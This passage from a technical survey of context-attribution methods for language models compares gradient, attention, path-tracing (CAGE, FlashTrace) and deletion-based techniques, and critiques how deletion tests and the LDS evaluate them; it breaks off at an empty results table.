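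Qi and colleagues compared these citations with human annotations of short answers in five languages, including Bengali and Finnish. They used only the 1,144 test examples for which they could reproduce the original model's answer. MIRAGE's citations agreed with the annotations 83.4% of the time, or 86.7% after they tuned its threshold on 142 annotated examples. The output of a separate 11-billion-parameter model, trained to classify whether one text supports another, agreed with them 84.2% of the time when it was given English translations. The annotators had marked which documents *supported* each answer, so this agreement shows that MIRAGE finds good evidence but doesn't establish that the evidence caused the answer.

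For longer answers, the researchers prompted two 7-billion-parameter models to include citations in their answers to questions from a Reddit forum. They then removed the citations and applied MIRAGE to the same text. No human annotations were available, so they used the support-judging model to determine which citations were correct.

| Model | Citations by | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
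| Zephyr β | The model itself | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr β | MIRAGE, top 5% | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat | The model itself | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | MIRAGE, top 5% | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

For Llama 2, recall rose but a smaller share of the citations were right. The models' own citations had low recall partly because the models left more than half of their sentences uncited. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test models trained to cite, so the comparison gives little evidence about newer systems.

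One disagreement shows how hard it is to judge such citations. Zephyr β generated the claim that entering a code on the keypad prevents false alarms, but a retrieved document said that the code stops the siren after an accidental alarm. The support-judging model identified this document as the source, while MIRAGE cited nothing. The researchers count MIRAGE as correct because the document doesn't support the claim. But Zephyr may well have misread the document, as in the example where a model mistakes Mara's departure time for her arrival time. If so, MIRAGE missed a document that caused the claim.

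### Attention weights as scores

Attention weights are the other kind of internal evidence. Each layer of a transformer has several *attention heads*. For each token, a head distributes a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it, then combines information from them in those proportions. To score a source, we can average the weight each of its tokens receives from the response tokens across all heads and layers, then add up these averages. The model already computes the weights when it writes the response, so scoring takes almost no extra computation.

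As noted earlier, the first token tends to attract attention, which distorts these scores. A head's weights must add up to 1, so even when no token has useful information for the head, the weight must go somewhere, often to a token without content, called an attention sink.

Information also moves between positions. After the first layer, the vector at a given position no longer represents only the token there. By the middle of the network, the vector at "min" in s2 may hold the whole journey time, and the one at "confirmed" in s4 may hold the departure time. When the model writes "16:50", a head that reads from "confirmed" could be retrieving "14:10", which could have come from s1. The attention weight measures only the last step, from "confirmed" to the current position.

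A high attention weight can also have little effect if the vector it multiplies is small. Pramanik and colleagues cite earlier research showing that one can often change attention weights without altering the prediction much. Averaging weights across heads also ignores that heads have different functions, which may help explain its uneven results in the ContextCite comparison.

### Learning which heads to trust

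*Learning to Attribute with Attention*, by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, addresses the differences between heads with a method called AT2. It gives each head its own coefficient θ and scores source s as

$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\,\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

where Attn is the attention from the response to the source in head h of layer ℓ. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers of 32 heads, that means 1,024 coefficients.

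AT2 learns its coefficients, θ, from ablations. For each of 2,000 training examples, the researchers removed a random half of the tokens 32 times, each time measuring the probability of a sentence in the response. They then adjusted θ to maximize the correlation between the sum of the remaining sources' scores and the measured log-odds. AT2 reuses the same coefficients for every response from a given model, whereas ContextCite fits new weights to each response.

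The heads that matter can be easy to interpret. When Phi-3.5-mini wrote a sentence listing the distances of a kicker's three field goals, one head in layer 19 gave high attention weights to the "27", "21" and "25" in the match report. Two other heads shown for comparison attended to apparently unrelated words.

The researchers tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 400 examples from each of four datasets. They measured the top-5 log-probability drop and the LDS. AT2 did better than averaged attention and gradient lengths, and about as well as fitting a separate surrogate to each response with many ablations. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. The paper shows these results in charts without exact values. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients trained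 on single tokens also worked for sentences.

In one application, the researchers kept only the highest-scored passages for 4,000 HotpotQA questions and asked the models again. Choosing passages by AT2 scores improved the answers more than choosing them by scores from 32 ablations per question.

Once trained, AT2 takes less than half the time of one forward pass, but training takes about 64,000 passes. Including training, AT2 uses less compute than running 32 ablations per response only after roughly 2,000 responses, or after about 250 if the alternative is 256 ablations. Ablation is the better choice for investigating a single suspicious answer unless trained coefficients for that model already exist.

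AT2 also keeps some of attention's weaknesses. Its score for a source doesn't capture how that source interacts with others. Attention also helps compute the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the one chosen. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, and the scores will credit the evidence for "dog" even when the model writes "cat".

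### Adding curvature and masking

HETA, the method of Pramanik and colleagues, combines attention with two other measurements. The score of token i for a target token is

$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

M follows attention through the layers to the target, using both the attention weights and the size of the vectors collected. S estimates *curvature*, the rate at which the gradient changes. I is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without token i masked. In the experiments, β and γ were both 0.5.

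Curvature is meant to detect influence where the gradient is zero. It can do so at the top of a smooth hill, but not in the researchers' own example, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2), which is flat around the starting point and so has zero curvature there too. Their estimator for S also covers only the curvature within a single token's embedding, so it can't be used to detect that s1 and s4 repeat each other.

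HETA's masking term does measure a large change, but it requires a separate masked input for every token, which is the computation that gradients and attention are supposed to avoid. Multiplying by M then lowers the score of any token with little attention flowing from it to the target, even if masking that token changed the prediction a lot.

HETA's reported results are very strong. One test places distracting sentences between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo" and measures how the output changes when tokens are perturbed according to their attribution scores. On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, HETA scored 10.3 on one of the test's two measures, compared with 2.05 for the best of nine other methods. The test resembles HETA's masking term, which may explain part of the lead.

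The second test used 2,000 prompts, each joining a story to a science passage and asking a question that only the science passage could answer. Pramanik and colleagues scale all of a method's scores to add up to 1, then define its result as the total score on important tokens in the science passage minus the total on those in the story. No result can exceed 1 under that definition, but they report 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA and more than 2 for several other methods. The paper also describes the labels for the important tokens as human annotations in places, although GPT-4o and GPT-5 produced them. The size of HETA's advantage needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

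### Memory, time and access

The table shows what each method needs to explain one token or statement.

| Method | Computation | What the analyst must be able to read |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length or a Jacobian Scope | One forward and one backward pass | Gradients at the embeddings |
| Integrated gradients | The same for every step (20 to 200 in the tests above) | Gradients, and the routing if the model has experts |
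| MIRAGE | One pass with the documents, one without, and a backward pass for each selected token | Output probabilities and gradients |
| Averaged attention | Almost none beyond the original run | Attention weights |
| AT2 | Less than half a forward pass, after training | Attention weights, or internal vectors from which to recompute them |
| HETA | A masked input for each token, plus second derivatives | Attention weights, internal vectors, gradients and second derivatives |

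Backward passes need more memory than rescoring, because the computer has to keep intermediate results from every layer. Their speed depends heavily on the set-up. Liu and colleagues switched off the gradients for the model's parameters, which attribution doesn't use, and timed a backward pass at 0.027 seconds and a forward pass at 0.069 seconds. The timings in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, from a different model and different hardware, imply that a backward pass takes about four times as long as a forward pass.

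HETA is the most computationally demanding of these methods. For 512 tokens with embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the full table of second derivatives would have about 4 trillion entries, so Pramanik and colleagues estimate it using random vectors and limit the calculation to short windows of text. They still report that HETA runs more slowly and uses more memory than other methods, and that it is less efficient on long texts.

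Storing attention weights can also take a lot of memory, about 200 gigabytes for a model with 1,024 heads and a 10,000-token prompt at two bytes per weight. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention avoid this by never storing the full table. AT2 needs only the weights from the response to the prompt, about 4 gigabytes for a 200-token response, and can recompute them from saved internal vectors.

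Every method in the table requires the model's weights. An analyst studying a closed commercial model can apply these methods only to an open-weight proxy, and the scores then describe the proxy.

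## Following influence through generated reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which causes problems for any method that scores an answer with the earlier text in place. Suppose the model writes "14:10 plus 2 h 40 min is 16:50. Mara arrives at 16:50." The first row of the table repeats the earlier result for s2, the sentence giving the journey time. The other two rows show invented results for the new response.

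| Tokens scored | Probability with s2 | Probability without s2 | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final "16:50", no reasoning | 0.90 | 0.01 | 4.50 |
| Final "16:50", after the reasoning | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| "2 h 40 min" in the reasoning | 0.95 | 0.002 | 6.16 |

Without s2, the model can still copy "16:50" from its own previous sentence, so s2 looks irrelevant to the answer. The influence of s2 appears earlier, at "2 h 40 min". Attributing the answer to earlier reasoning, as AT2 can do, does not show where that reasoning came from.

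Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured the problem on Qwen3-8B, using questions that required finding several items scattered through a long text. They traced correct answers back with AttnLRP, a method that passes credit backwards through the network layer by layer. The reasoning received about 80% of the credit, rising to over 90% as it got longer. Of the prompt tokens needed for the answer, 26% were among the top-scoring 10% when the model answered directly, compared with fewer than 10% when it reasoned first.

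Conversations have the same problem when an answer depends on an earlier reply that itself depended on something older. Tang and colleagues found that when the source was two steps back, ordinary attribution gave any score to fewer than 20% of the correct turns. Tracing each intermediate reply back to its own sources kept that share above 50% at every depth. But step-by-step tracing also raised the recall of a baseline that compares the meaning of texts without looking inside the model, from 39.8% to 76.5% on one dataset. So part of the gain comes from reconstructing a plausible history.

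### Direct and total influence

The 0.01 in the table is the direct influence of s2 on the answer, with the reasoning held fixed. *Total influence* also includes the effect of s2 on the reasoning and, through it, on the answer. Write a for the answer, g for the reasoning the model wrote and P∖s for the prompt without source s. The direct influence of s is

$$\log p(a \mid P, g) - \log p(a \mid P \setminus s, g)$$

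For total influence, the reasoning has to be free to change, so we average over every text h that the model might have written instead:

$$\log \sum_h p(h \mid P)\,p(a \mid P, h) \;-\; \log \sum_h p(h \mid P \setminus s)\,p(a \mid P \setminus s, h)$$

We can't sum over all possible reasoning texts, but we can estimate the sums by regenerating the response many times with and without s and counting how often the model gives the answer in each case. Without s2, the model would almost never answer "16:50".

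Smaller effects are hard to measure this way. Suppose the model answers 16:50 in 90% of runs with the full prompt and in 80% without s1, the departure sentence that s4 partly repeats. With 20 runs of each, the standard error of the difference is about 11 percentage points, which is larger than the difference. Reducing it to 2 points takes 625 runs of each. Testing all four sentences would then take 3,125 responses, or more than 6 million tokens if each response has 2,000.

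Regeneration also changes the question from why the model wrote *this* response to what it tends to write. Learning that other runs would have taken the time from s4 does little to explain why this particular reasoning mentions 14:10. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between effects on a distribution of reasoning texts and effects within a single one. It studies single texts partly because resampling requires much more computation.

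### Adding up the paths

Walker and Ewetz try to recover the influence that passes through the reasoning, using a method that doesn't require generating new text. The method, Context Attribution via Graph Explanations (CAGE), treats the prompt and response as a network of sentences in which earlier sentences influence later ones.

It starts with an ordinary attribution method, such as deletion or integrated gradients, and uses it to score every generated sentence against *all* the text before it. This gives a table T, where T_ij is the direct influence of sentence j on sentence i. CAGE then sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its sum:

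$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik}, 0)}$$

Each generated sentence now has shares of influence that add up to one. In the invented example below, P1 and P2 are prompt sentences, and the model generated G1, G2 and G3 in that order.

| | P1 | P2 | G1 | G2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 draws on | 0.90 | 0.10 | – | – |
| G2 draws on | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | – |
| G3 draws on | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

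If G3 is the answer, its direct scores are 0.05 for P1 and 0.15 for P2. To include influence through G1 and G2, CAGE multiplies the shares along each path and adds the products.

| Path to G3 | From P1 | From P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Through G1 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| Through G2 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
| Through G1, then G2 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.324 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 |
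| All paths | 0.614 | 0.386 |

The order reverses. P2 has three times the direct score of P1, but P1 dominates G1, and much of the reasoning rests on G1.

For a long response, matrix algebra does the same sum. A contains the one-step paths, A² the two-step paths, and so on, so the total is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends because a sentence can only influence later ones. To explain several sentences together, CAGE adds up their rows of Y.

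The paper also gives a formula for a single sentence, equation 3, which disagrees with the matrix formula if we read it literally. It includes only the direct scores and the paths with one sentence in between. That leaves out the fourth row of the table and gives 0.29 for P1 and 0.35 for P2, so P2 would still come first. These scores add up to 0.64, although Walker and Ewetz state that prompt scores sum to one. Only the matrix formula has that property, so it is the one to implement.

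### How CAGE did in tests

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with what they call row attribution, which uses the same direct scores but ignores the generated text. They used five base methods on Llama 3 models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion.

In one test, the models solved arithmetic problems of at least three sentences, with the distractor "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the original sentences. The attribution methods were used to explain the last sentence of each response. A good attribution should credit all the original sentences, so the score was the number of them that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE scored higher than row attribution in 17 of 20 combinations of model and base method, with an average gain of 40%.

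The gains behind this average varied widely by base method. Calculated from the published scores, the mean gain was about 90% with deletion and 84% with ReAGent, which replaces text with plausible alternatives. It was only about 6% with the two methods based on integrated gradients, and all three losses occurred with those methods. Even with CAGE, the deletion scores covered only 42–44% of the needed sentences.

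The coverage measure also has a serious flaw, because it can give full marks to a method that scores every sentence the same. Suppose a problem has three needed sentences and two distractors. An equal share among the needed sentences would be 1/3, so any share between 1/6 and 1/2 counts as covered. Scoring all five sentences equally gives each a share of 1/5, which covers all three needed ones. This happens whenever distractors don't outnumber needed sentences, and in the paper's illustrated example the two alternate. Adding up many paths tends to even out the scores, so some of CAGE's gain may come from flatter scores instead of better ones.

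The other tests deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how fast the probability of the output fell. They used the arithmetic problems, a set of multi-step questions called MorehopQA, and a task of listing three out of nine facts. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, with average improvements of 11–16%. This is much more consistent than the coverage result, although some margins were as small as 0.001. In the listing task, the researchers chose the "response" at random from the facts in the prompt, so those scores don't explain text the model generated.

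The results of these deletion tests depend heavily on which tokens' probability they score. The paper refers to the probability of the original output, but doesn't specify whether this means the sentence being explained or the whole response. If the tests score only the final sentence and leave the reasoning in place, deleting s2 in the train example would hardly move the curve. Direct scores should then do best, because they measure exactly that effect. CAGE's wins are easier to understand if the tests score the whole response. Pan and colleagues, who adapted several of their baselines from Walker and Ewetz's implementation, score the reasoning and answer together.

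But in that case the comparison is uneven, because row attribution explains only the selected sentences, while the test also covers the reasoning that led to them. A fairer baseline would add up the direct scores for every generated sentence, but Walker and Ewetz don't report one. They also don't compare CAGE's scores with regenerated answers, which would be the most relevant check on a claim about total influence.

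### What the calculation assumes

Because each row sums to one, all the credit for an answer eventually reaches the prompt. CAGE therefore can't show that the prompt didn't matter. If a model writes from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, the scores for the sentences in the prompt still add up to 1. ContextCite's scores can all be small, so its highest score of 0.04 for the question about Robert Askin was informative.

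The same scaling can turn tiny effects into large shares. In the train example, removing s2 lowers the log-probability of the final "16:50" by 0.01. Removing the reasoning sentence might lower it by only 0.10, since the model could redo the sum from the prompt. CAGE turns these falls into shares of about 0.1 and 0.9, the same shares it would give for falls of 1 and 10, so the unscaled falls are worth publishing next to the shares.

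Setting negative scores to zero discards information about inhibition. A sentence warning that the 14:10 often runs late might make "16:50" less likely, but its direct score would be zero. Another sentence calling that warning out of date could support the answer by weakening the warning's effect on the reasoning. CAGE would leave out this influence too, because the path depends on negative links.

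The calculation also assumes that influence passes through a sentence in fixed proportions. Suppose the model writes "The train leaves at 14:10 from a station with blue café chairs", and that this sentence depends equally on s1 and s3. If the answer depends 0.8 on this sentence and 0.2 on s2, then s1 and s3 each get 0.4. The café chairs (s3) score twice as high as the journey time (s2), although the answer depends only on the departure time in that sentence. Smaller units would help, but there would be many more of them.

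A more basic difficulty is that the two links in a path measure different things. The link from s2 to the reasoning measures how much less likely that reasoning becomes without s2, while the link from the reasoning to the answer measures how removing the reasoning affects the answer. But without s2, the model would have written different reasoning, perhaps with a wrong journey time, and multiplying the links doesn't estimate how that reasoning would affect the answer.

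Walker and Ewetz defend CAGE as a "structured abstraction" for tracing influence, not an account of the model's internal computation. They point out that many established methods, including integrated gradients, also rely on linear simplifications, and that others suppress negative signals. They argue that negative scores would make the totals unstable because signs would flip along a path and effects would cancel.

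They tested this on 100 MorehopQA questions by removing the constraints. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for Qwen3-8B (lower is better).

| Base method | Row attribution | CAGE | CAGE without row scaling | CAGE without scaling, negatives kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.241 | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.214 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.364 | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.354 |

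Scaling clearly improves the deletion scores. For the other base method, CAGE did slightly better without scaling, although the paper claims that removing either constraint consistently makes the results worse. On a larger 14-billion-parameter model, all three versions of CAGE tied when using that base method.

The instability is expected when the scores are raw falls in log-probability, because two falls of 5 multiply to 25. The problem is the scale of the scores, not their sign. The ablation doesn't include a version that keeps negative scores while limiting the size of each row, so it can't show whether discarding inhibition was necessary. Walker and Ewetz suggest signed graphs as future work.

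### Tracing thousands of reasoning tokens

Long reasoning also makes path methods slow, because they require attributions for every generated sentence or token, not just the answer. Pan and colleagues estimate that integrated gradients can take more than 10 hours for a response of 5,000 tokens. Their method, FlashTrace, treats the whole reasoning as one target. It first scores all the earlier text against the answer. It then uses the scores of the reasoning tokens as weights in a second pass, which traces the reasoning back to the prompt. This took under 20 seconds for 5,000 tokens, compared with over 38 minutes for the fastest alternative they tested.

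The second pass can be repeated, but Pan and colleagues normally run it only once because they found that usually enough. In the case above, if shares combined as they do in CAGE, one extra pass would give P1 0.29 and P2 0.35, the same values as equation 3 read literally, so P2 would still be ahead. A second extra pass would add the missing path and put P1 first. On MorehopQA, FlashTrace's deletion scores were 6–10% worse than those of a version that traces every reasoning token separately, but it took 0.7 seconds instead of 11. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which covers models that reason about images and text, adds up direct and indirect influence across the whole reasoning text.

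FlashTrace's best results come from tasks where the model must follow a chain of variable assignments through a long text. It found 51–76% of the needed tokens, while no other method tested found more than 26%. None of those other methods traced through the reasoning. CAGE, the other path method, wasn't tested, so we can't tell how it compares with FlashTrace. Pan and colleagues note that their scores measure how much of a token's internal representation reaches the target, not the token's causal effect.

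AttriCoT, a method from Wei and colleagues, again uses deletion. It removes each sentence of the prompt and the reasoning once and measures how the probability of every later sentence changes. Each pass therefore measures the effect on many targets, and the number of passes grows only in proportion to the number of sentences. A linear model turns the measurements into a score for each pair of sentences.

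AttriCoT was tested on four open-weight reasoning models of 8 to 14 billion parameters by removing the highest-scored sentences before each target and measuring how far the target's log-probability fell. On school mathematics problems, the falls were 3–19% larger than with the better version of Thought Anchors, the closest existing method. Doubling the number of passes improved the scores by less than 1%. Asking a language model to rank the sentences did much worse than either method, even when that model had written the reasoning.

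AttriCoT's scores suggest that models use the prompt heavily at the start of their reasoning, then less, then more again in the second half. Wei and colleagues think the later rise may come from models checking an answer against the question, but they haven't confirmed this. The scores measure only direct influence, so s2 would score high for "2 h 40 min" and low for the final "16:50". An analyst can trace the links from s2 to "2 h 40 min" and from there to "16:50" by eye, without multiplying scores.

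In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain the whole response at once, so they don't need to trace paths between sentences. They run the model with the original prompt and again with all the sources masked, keeping the response fixed, and divide the difference in the response's log-probability among the source tokens. Scores can be negative, and they sum to the measured difference. If masking all the sources doesn't change the log-probability, the scores sum to zero, which CAGE's scores never do.

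An ordinary gradient can't divide up such a large change exactly, because several quantities change together. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3. Their product rises by 1.6, from 0.2 to 1.8. The gradient at the original prompt, where the weight is 0.6 and the value is 3, overestimates this change as 0.6 × 2 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.4. DeltaTrace instead uses the average weight and value across the two runs, which gives the correct total, 0.4 × 2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.6. It repeats this kind of step backwards through the network.

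On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best deletion curves on 10 of 13 tasks. FlashTrace did best on the other three, in which the model had to look up several keys at once. However, the test scored the reasoning and the answer together, which is what DeltaTrace explains, whereas FlashTrace starts from the answer. DeltaTrace's whole-response scores can mislead someone who only wants to know about the answer, because a passage that the model discussed at length and then rejected can score as highly as one that decided the result. Limiting the target to the answer would bring back the original problem, because the reasoning stays fixed.

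Finally, the written reasoning may not have produced the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tests this by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and making the model answer immediately. If adding a sentence doesn't change the probability of the answer, that sentence contributed nothing by this measure. The experiment includes only cases where reasoning clearly improved the answer, so it would have excluded Mara's question, which the model could answer correctly without reasoning.

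*Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) argues that this kind of test underestimates indirect contributions. Restating a problem or ruling out a wrong approach may not immediately make the right answer more likely, but later steps can depend on it. The paper instead uses integrated gradients, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

### When the reasoning is hidden

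All the methods for tracing influence through reasoning need the exact reasoning text, and most also need log-probabilities or the model's weights. Some companies hide their commercial models' reasoning or show only a summary. An analyst then can't compute the prompt's direct influence on the answer, because that requires holding the reasoning text fixed.

A summary of the reasoning can't substitute for the reasoning itself. A summary such as "I added the journey time to the departure time" omits the words "2 h 40 min", where the influence of s2 was easiest to see. Scoring the answer after the summary would also measure a response to text that the model may never have read. An open-weight proxy could score the answer with no reasoning between it and the prompt, but for a hard problem the proxy might assign the right answer a low probability whatever the prompt contained.

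Regeneration still works because it needs only the final answers. It measures total influence, which is often what a user wants to know, but it can't show where in the reasoning a source had its effect. The number of runs limits how many sources we can test. Twenty runs for each deletion from a 98-sentence prompt, plus twenty with the full prompt, would take 1,980 responses and still detect only large changes. As in AttriBoT, it is more practical to remove duplicates, delete whole documents first, and test single sentences only in documents whose deletion changes the answer.

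## Testing scores by deleting text

In the simplified train example, the departure sentence s1 has a leave-one-out score of 0, a Shapley value of 1 and a linear weight of 1.5. The model contains no record of which number is right, so researchers usually test scores by deleting the highest-scoring sources, or keeping only those, and measuring how the response's probability changes.

### The measures

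The *top-k log-probability drop* is the most direct. With C for the context, Q for the question, R for the response and T_k for the k highest-scored sources, it is

$$\text{Drop}_k = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus T_k, Q)$$

A larger drop means the method found sources that the response depended on more. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report the drop for k = 1, 3 and 5.

Any single k is an arbitrary cut-off. *Comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*, two measures from the 2020 benchmark ERASER, can average over all of them. Let f be the output to be tested, such as a probability or log-probability. Let C₋ₖ be the context without the top k of its d sources, and C₊ₖ the context with only those k. In the form given by Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, the two measures are

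$$\text{Comp} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d}\big[f(C) - f(C_{-k})\big], \qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d}\big[f(C) - f(C_{+k})\big]$$

Good attribution scores have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, because deleting the top sources should quickly lower the output's probability, and a few of those sources should be enough to restore it.

Many papers report *deletion and insertion curves* instead. The deletion curve plots f(C₋ₖ) against the share of the text removed, and the insertion curve plots f(C₊ₖ) against the share restored. A good ranking gives a small area under the deletion curve and a large one under the insertion curve. If the area is the curve's average height, comprehensiveness is f(C) minus the deletion area, and sufficiency is f(C) minus the insertion area. For a given response, comprehensiveness therefore ranks methods in the same order as the deletion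 area, and sufficiency in the same order as the insertion area. Some papers label the areas "RISE", after a 2018 method for explaining image classifiers that used them.

All these measures depend only on the *order* of the scores. Scores of 1, 4, 0 and 1 for the four train sentences get the same marks as 3.9, 4.0, 0 and 3.9, although the second set makes s1 look almost as important as s2. Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), a later variant of the curves, also penalises a mismatch between the size of the scores and the size of the changes.

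The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) uses the sizes too. It draws m random ablations v₁, …, v_m, each a list of ones and zeros recording which sources stay in. The predicted effect of an ablation is the sum of the scores τ_j of the sources it keeps, and the LDS is the rank correlation ρ between predictions and measurements:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\{f(v_1), \ldots, f(v_m)\},\; \Big\{\sum_j \tau_j v_{1j}, \ldots, \sum_j \tau_j v_{mj}\Big\}\Big)$$

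### What the tests can see in the train example

The log-odds of "16:50" rise by 6 if the prompt contains s2 and at least one of s1 and s4. The table shows the results of applying the tests to this gain, with averages where a method leaves ties or the order is random.

| Ranking | Drop, top 1 removed | Comprehensiveness | Gain, only top 2 kept | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 4.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
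| Shapley values or linear fit | 6 | 4.8 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Random order | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 |

Removing s2 alone lowers the gain by the full 6 units, and no later deletion can lower it further. Every ranking that starts with s2 therefore gets a comprehensiveness of 4.8, even if the café chairs come second, so the deletion test can't be used to evaluate which item is ranked second.

Keeping only the top sources does test it. Leave-one-out gives s1, s3 and s4 a score of 0 each, so a random tie-break puts the useless s3 in second place one time in three. The prompt then contains only the journey time and the colour of the chairs, and the gain is 0. Shapley values and the linear fit always put s2 and a departure sentence in the top two.

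The sufficiency test can also miss a ranking error. Once s2 and s1 are in the prompt, adding s4 changes nothing, so the ranking s2, s1, s3, s4 scores perfectly on both tests even though it places s3, the sentence about the chairs, above s4, which could have supplied the departure time. Deleting s1 and s4 together would reveal the mistake, but neither test does that when s2 is ranked first.

The LDS uses such combinations. Over all 16 subsets, it is 0.77 for the leave-one-out scores and 0.86 for the other two methods. Even giving every sentence the *same* score produces an LDS of 0.66, because subsets differ in size and a larger subset is more likely to contain the sentences that matter. This effect would be much weaker in a long prompt where only a few sentences matter, and computing the LDS for equal scores is an easy way to check for it.

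### Random rankings as the minimum

Deleting almost any text changes the output, partly because it leaves an unusual prompt, so a drop means little until it is compared with the effect of randomly deleting the same amount of text. Zhou and Shah tested several methods on a classifier that judges whether film reviews are positive, scoring single words and using the classifier's probability as the output.

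| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |
| Gradient length | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| SHAP (approximate Shapley values) | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| LIME (a linear fit to random ablations) | 0.682 | 0.033 |

Gradients score 0.327 on comprehensiveness, but a random order scores two thirds as much, so the gradient score alone is weak evidence that the method finds words that matter.

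A random ranking can also show that a test is broken. One measure starts from an empty text, adds words from the least to the most important, and checks how steadily the output rises. Random rankings scored highest, with a correlation of 0.60 against 0.34 to 0.52 for the real methods. Zhou and Shah traced this to words that count against the prediction, such as "boring" in a favourable review. A good method ranks those words lowest, so the test adds them first and the output falls before it rises. A random order spreads them out, so the output rises more steadily. Without the random ranking for comparison, someone relying on this measure might have chosen a poor method.

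For context attribution, the random sets should match the deleted sources in length as well as number, since removing five long paragraphs changes a prompt more than removing five short sentences. A stable average also requires several random orders.

### Methods that win by construction

No method can beat exact leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because its scores are the drops from removing one source. This guarantee holds only for k = 1. If the answer didn't depend on s2 and either departure time were enough, the best pair to delete would be s1 and s4, but leave-one-out would score both 0 and provide no basis for choosing them.

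The LDS favours ContextCite in a similar way, because ContextCite fits its scores to the same kind of random ablations. A high LDS is still informative, because the test can use ablations that were left out of the fit, and ContextCite would do badly on them if the model's response were not close to linear. But outscoring a method designed for another purpose is weak evidence of which method is better in general.

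Zhou and Shah went further and argued that an attribution method can search directly for the ranking that scores best on a deletion test. The test uses only the model's outputs on shortened inputs, and the method can query those same outputs. When we grade a classifier, by contrast, we compare its answers with labels it couldn't see.

They built such a method using *beam search* to maximize comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. The search tries each word in first place and keeps the most promising partial rankings, then repeatedly extends these by one word and keeps the best, until every word is ranked. With 100 partial rankings kept at each step, it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020, better than every other method in the table. With only one ranking kept, it still beat LIME and took 0.38 seconds per sentence instead of 4.75.

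The rankings found by search were optimised for one test, but they did better on others than Zhou and Shah had feared. They needed the fewest deletions to flip the classifier's decision, and they held up well when the researchers shuffled them slightly. Zhou and Shah conclude that anyone who accepts comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of quality should use the search.

Their last experiment gives a reason to be more cautious about accepting them. They replaced the reviews' labels with random ones, planted text that revealed the new label, and retrained the classifier, so that only the planted text could help it predict the labels. They therefore knew which words should matter to the classifier, which deletion tests don't establish. The table shows the share of planted words each method found, measured as precision on the top-ranked words.

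| Planted signal | Search | LIME | SHAP | One word at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One telling word added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| A telling sentence added, both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| A telling sentence added, one class only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Common words swapped, both classes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The method that was best at the deletion tests led clearly in only one of these four cases. In that case, deleting the planted sentence turns a review of one class into a normal review of the other, which is the kind of change that scores well on a deletion test. Where both classes carried a signal, removing it left the classifier with no evidence for either class, and the search lost its lead. These results show that the ranking with the best deletion score can differ from the ranking that best recovers a known mechanism. They come from one small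 classifier and artificial signals, so they don't establish which method to use on a language model.

### Four context attribution methods compared

The same pattern appears in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026). It compares ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM on the question-answering datasets TyDi QA and HotpotQA, and on news summaries from CNN/Daily Mail. Drop@1 in the table is the top-1 log-probability drop.

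| Model | Method | TyDi QA Drop@1 | TyDi QA LDS | HotpotQA Drop@1 | HotpotQA LDS | CNN/DM Drop@1 | CNN/DM LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
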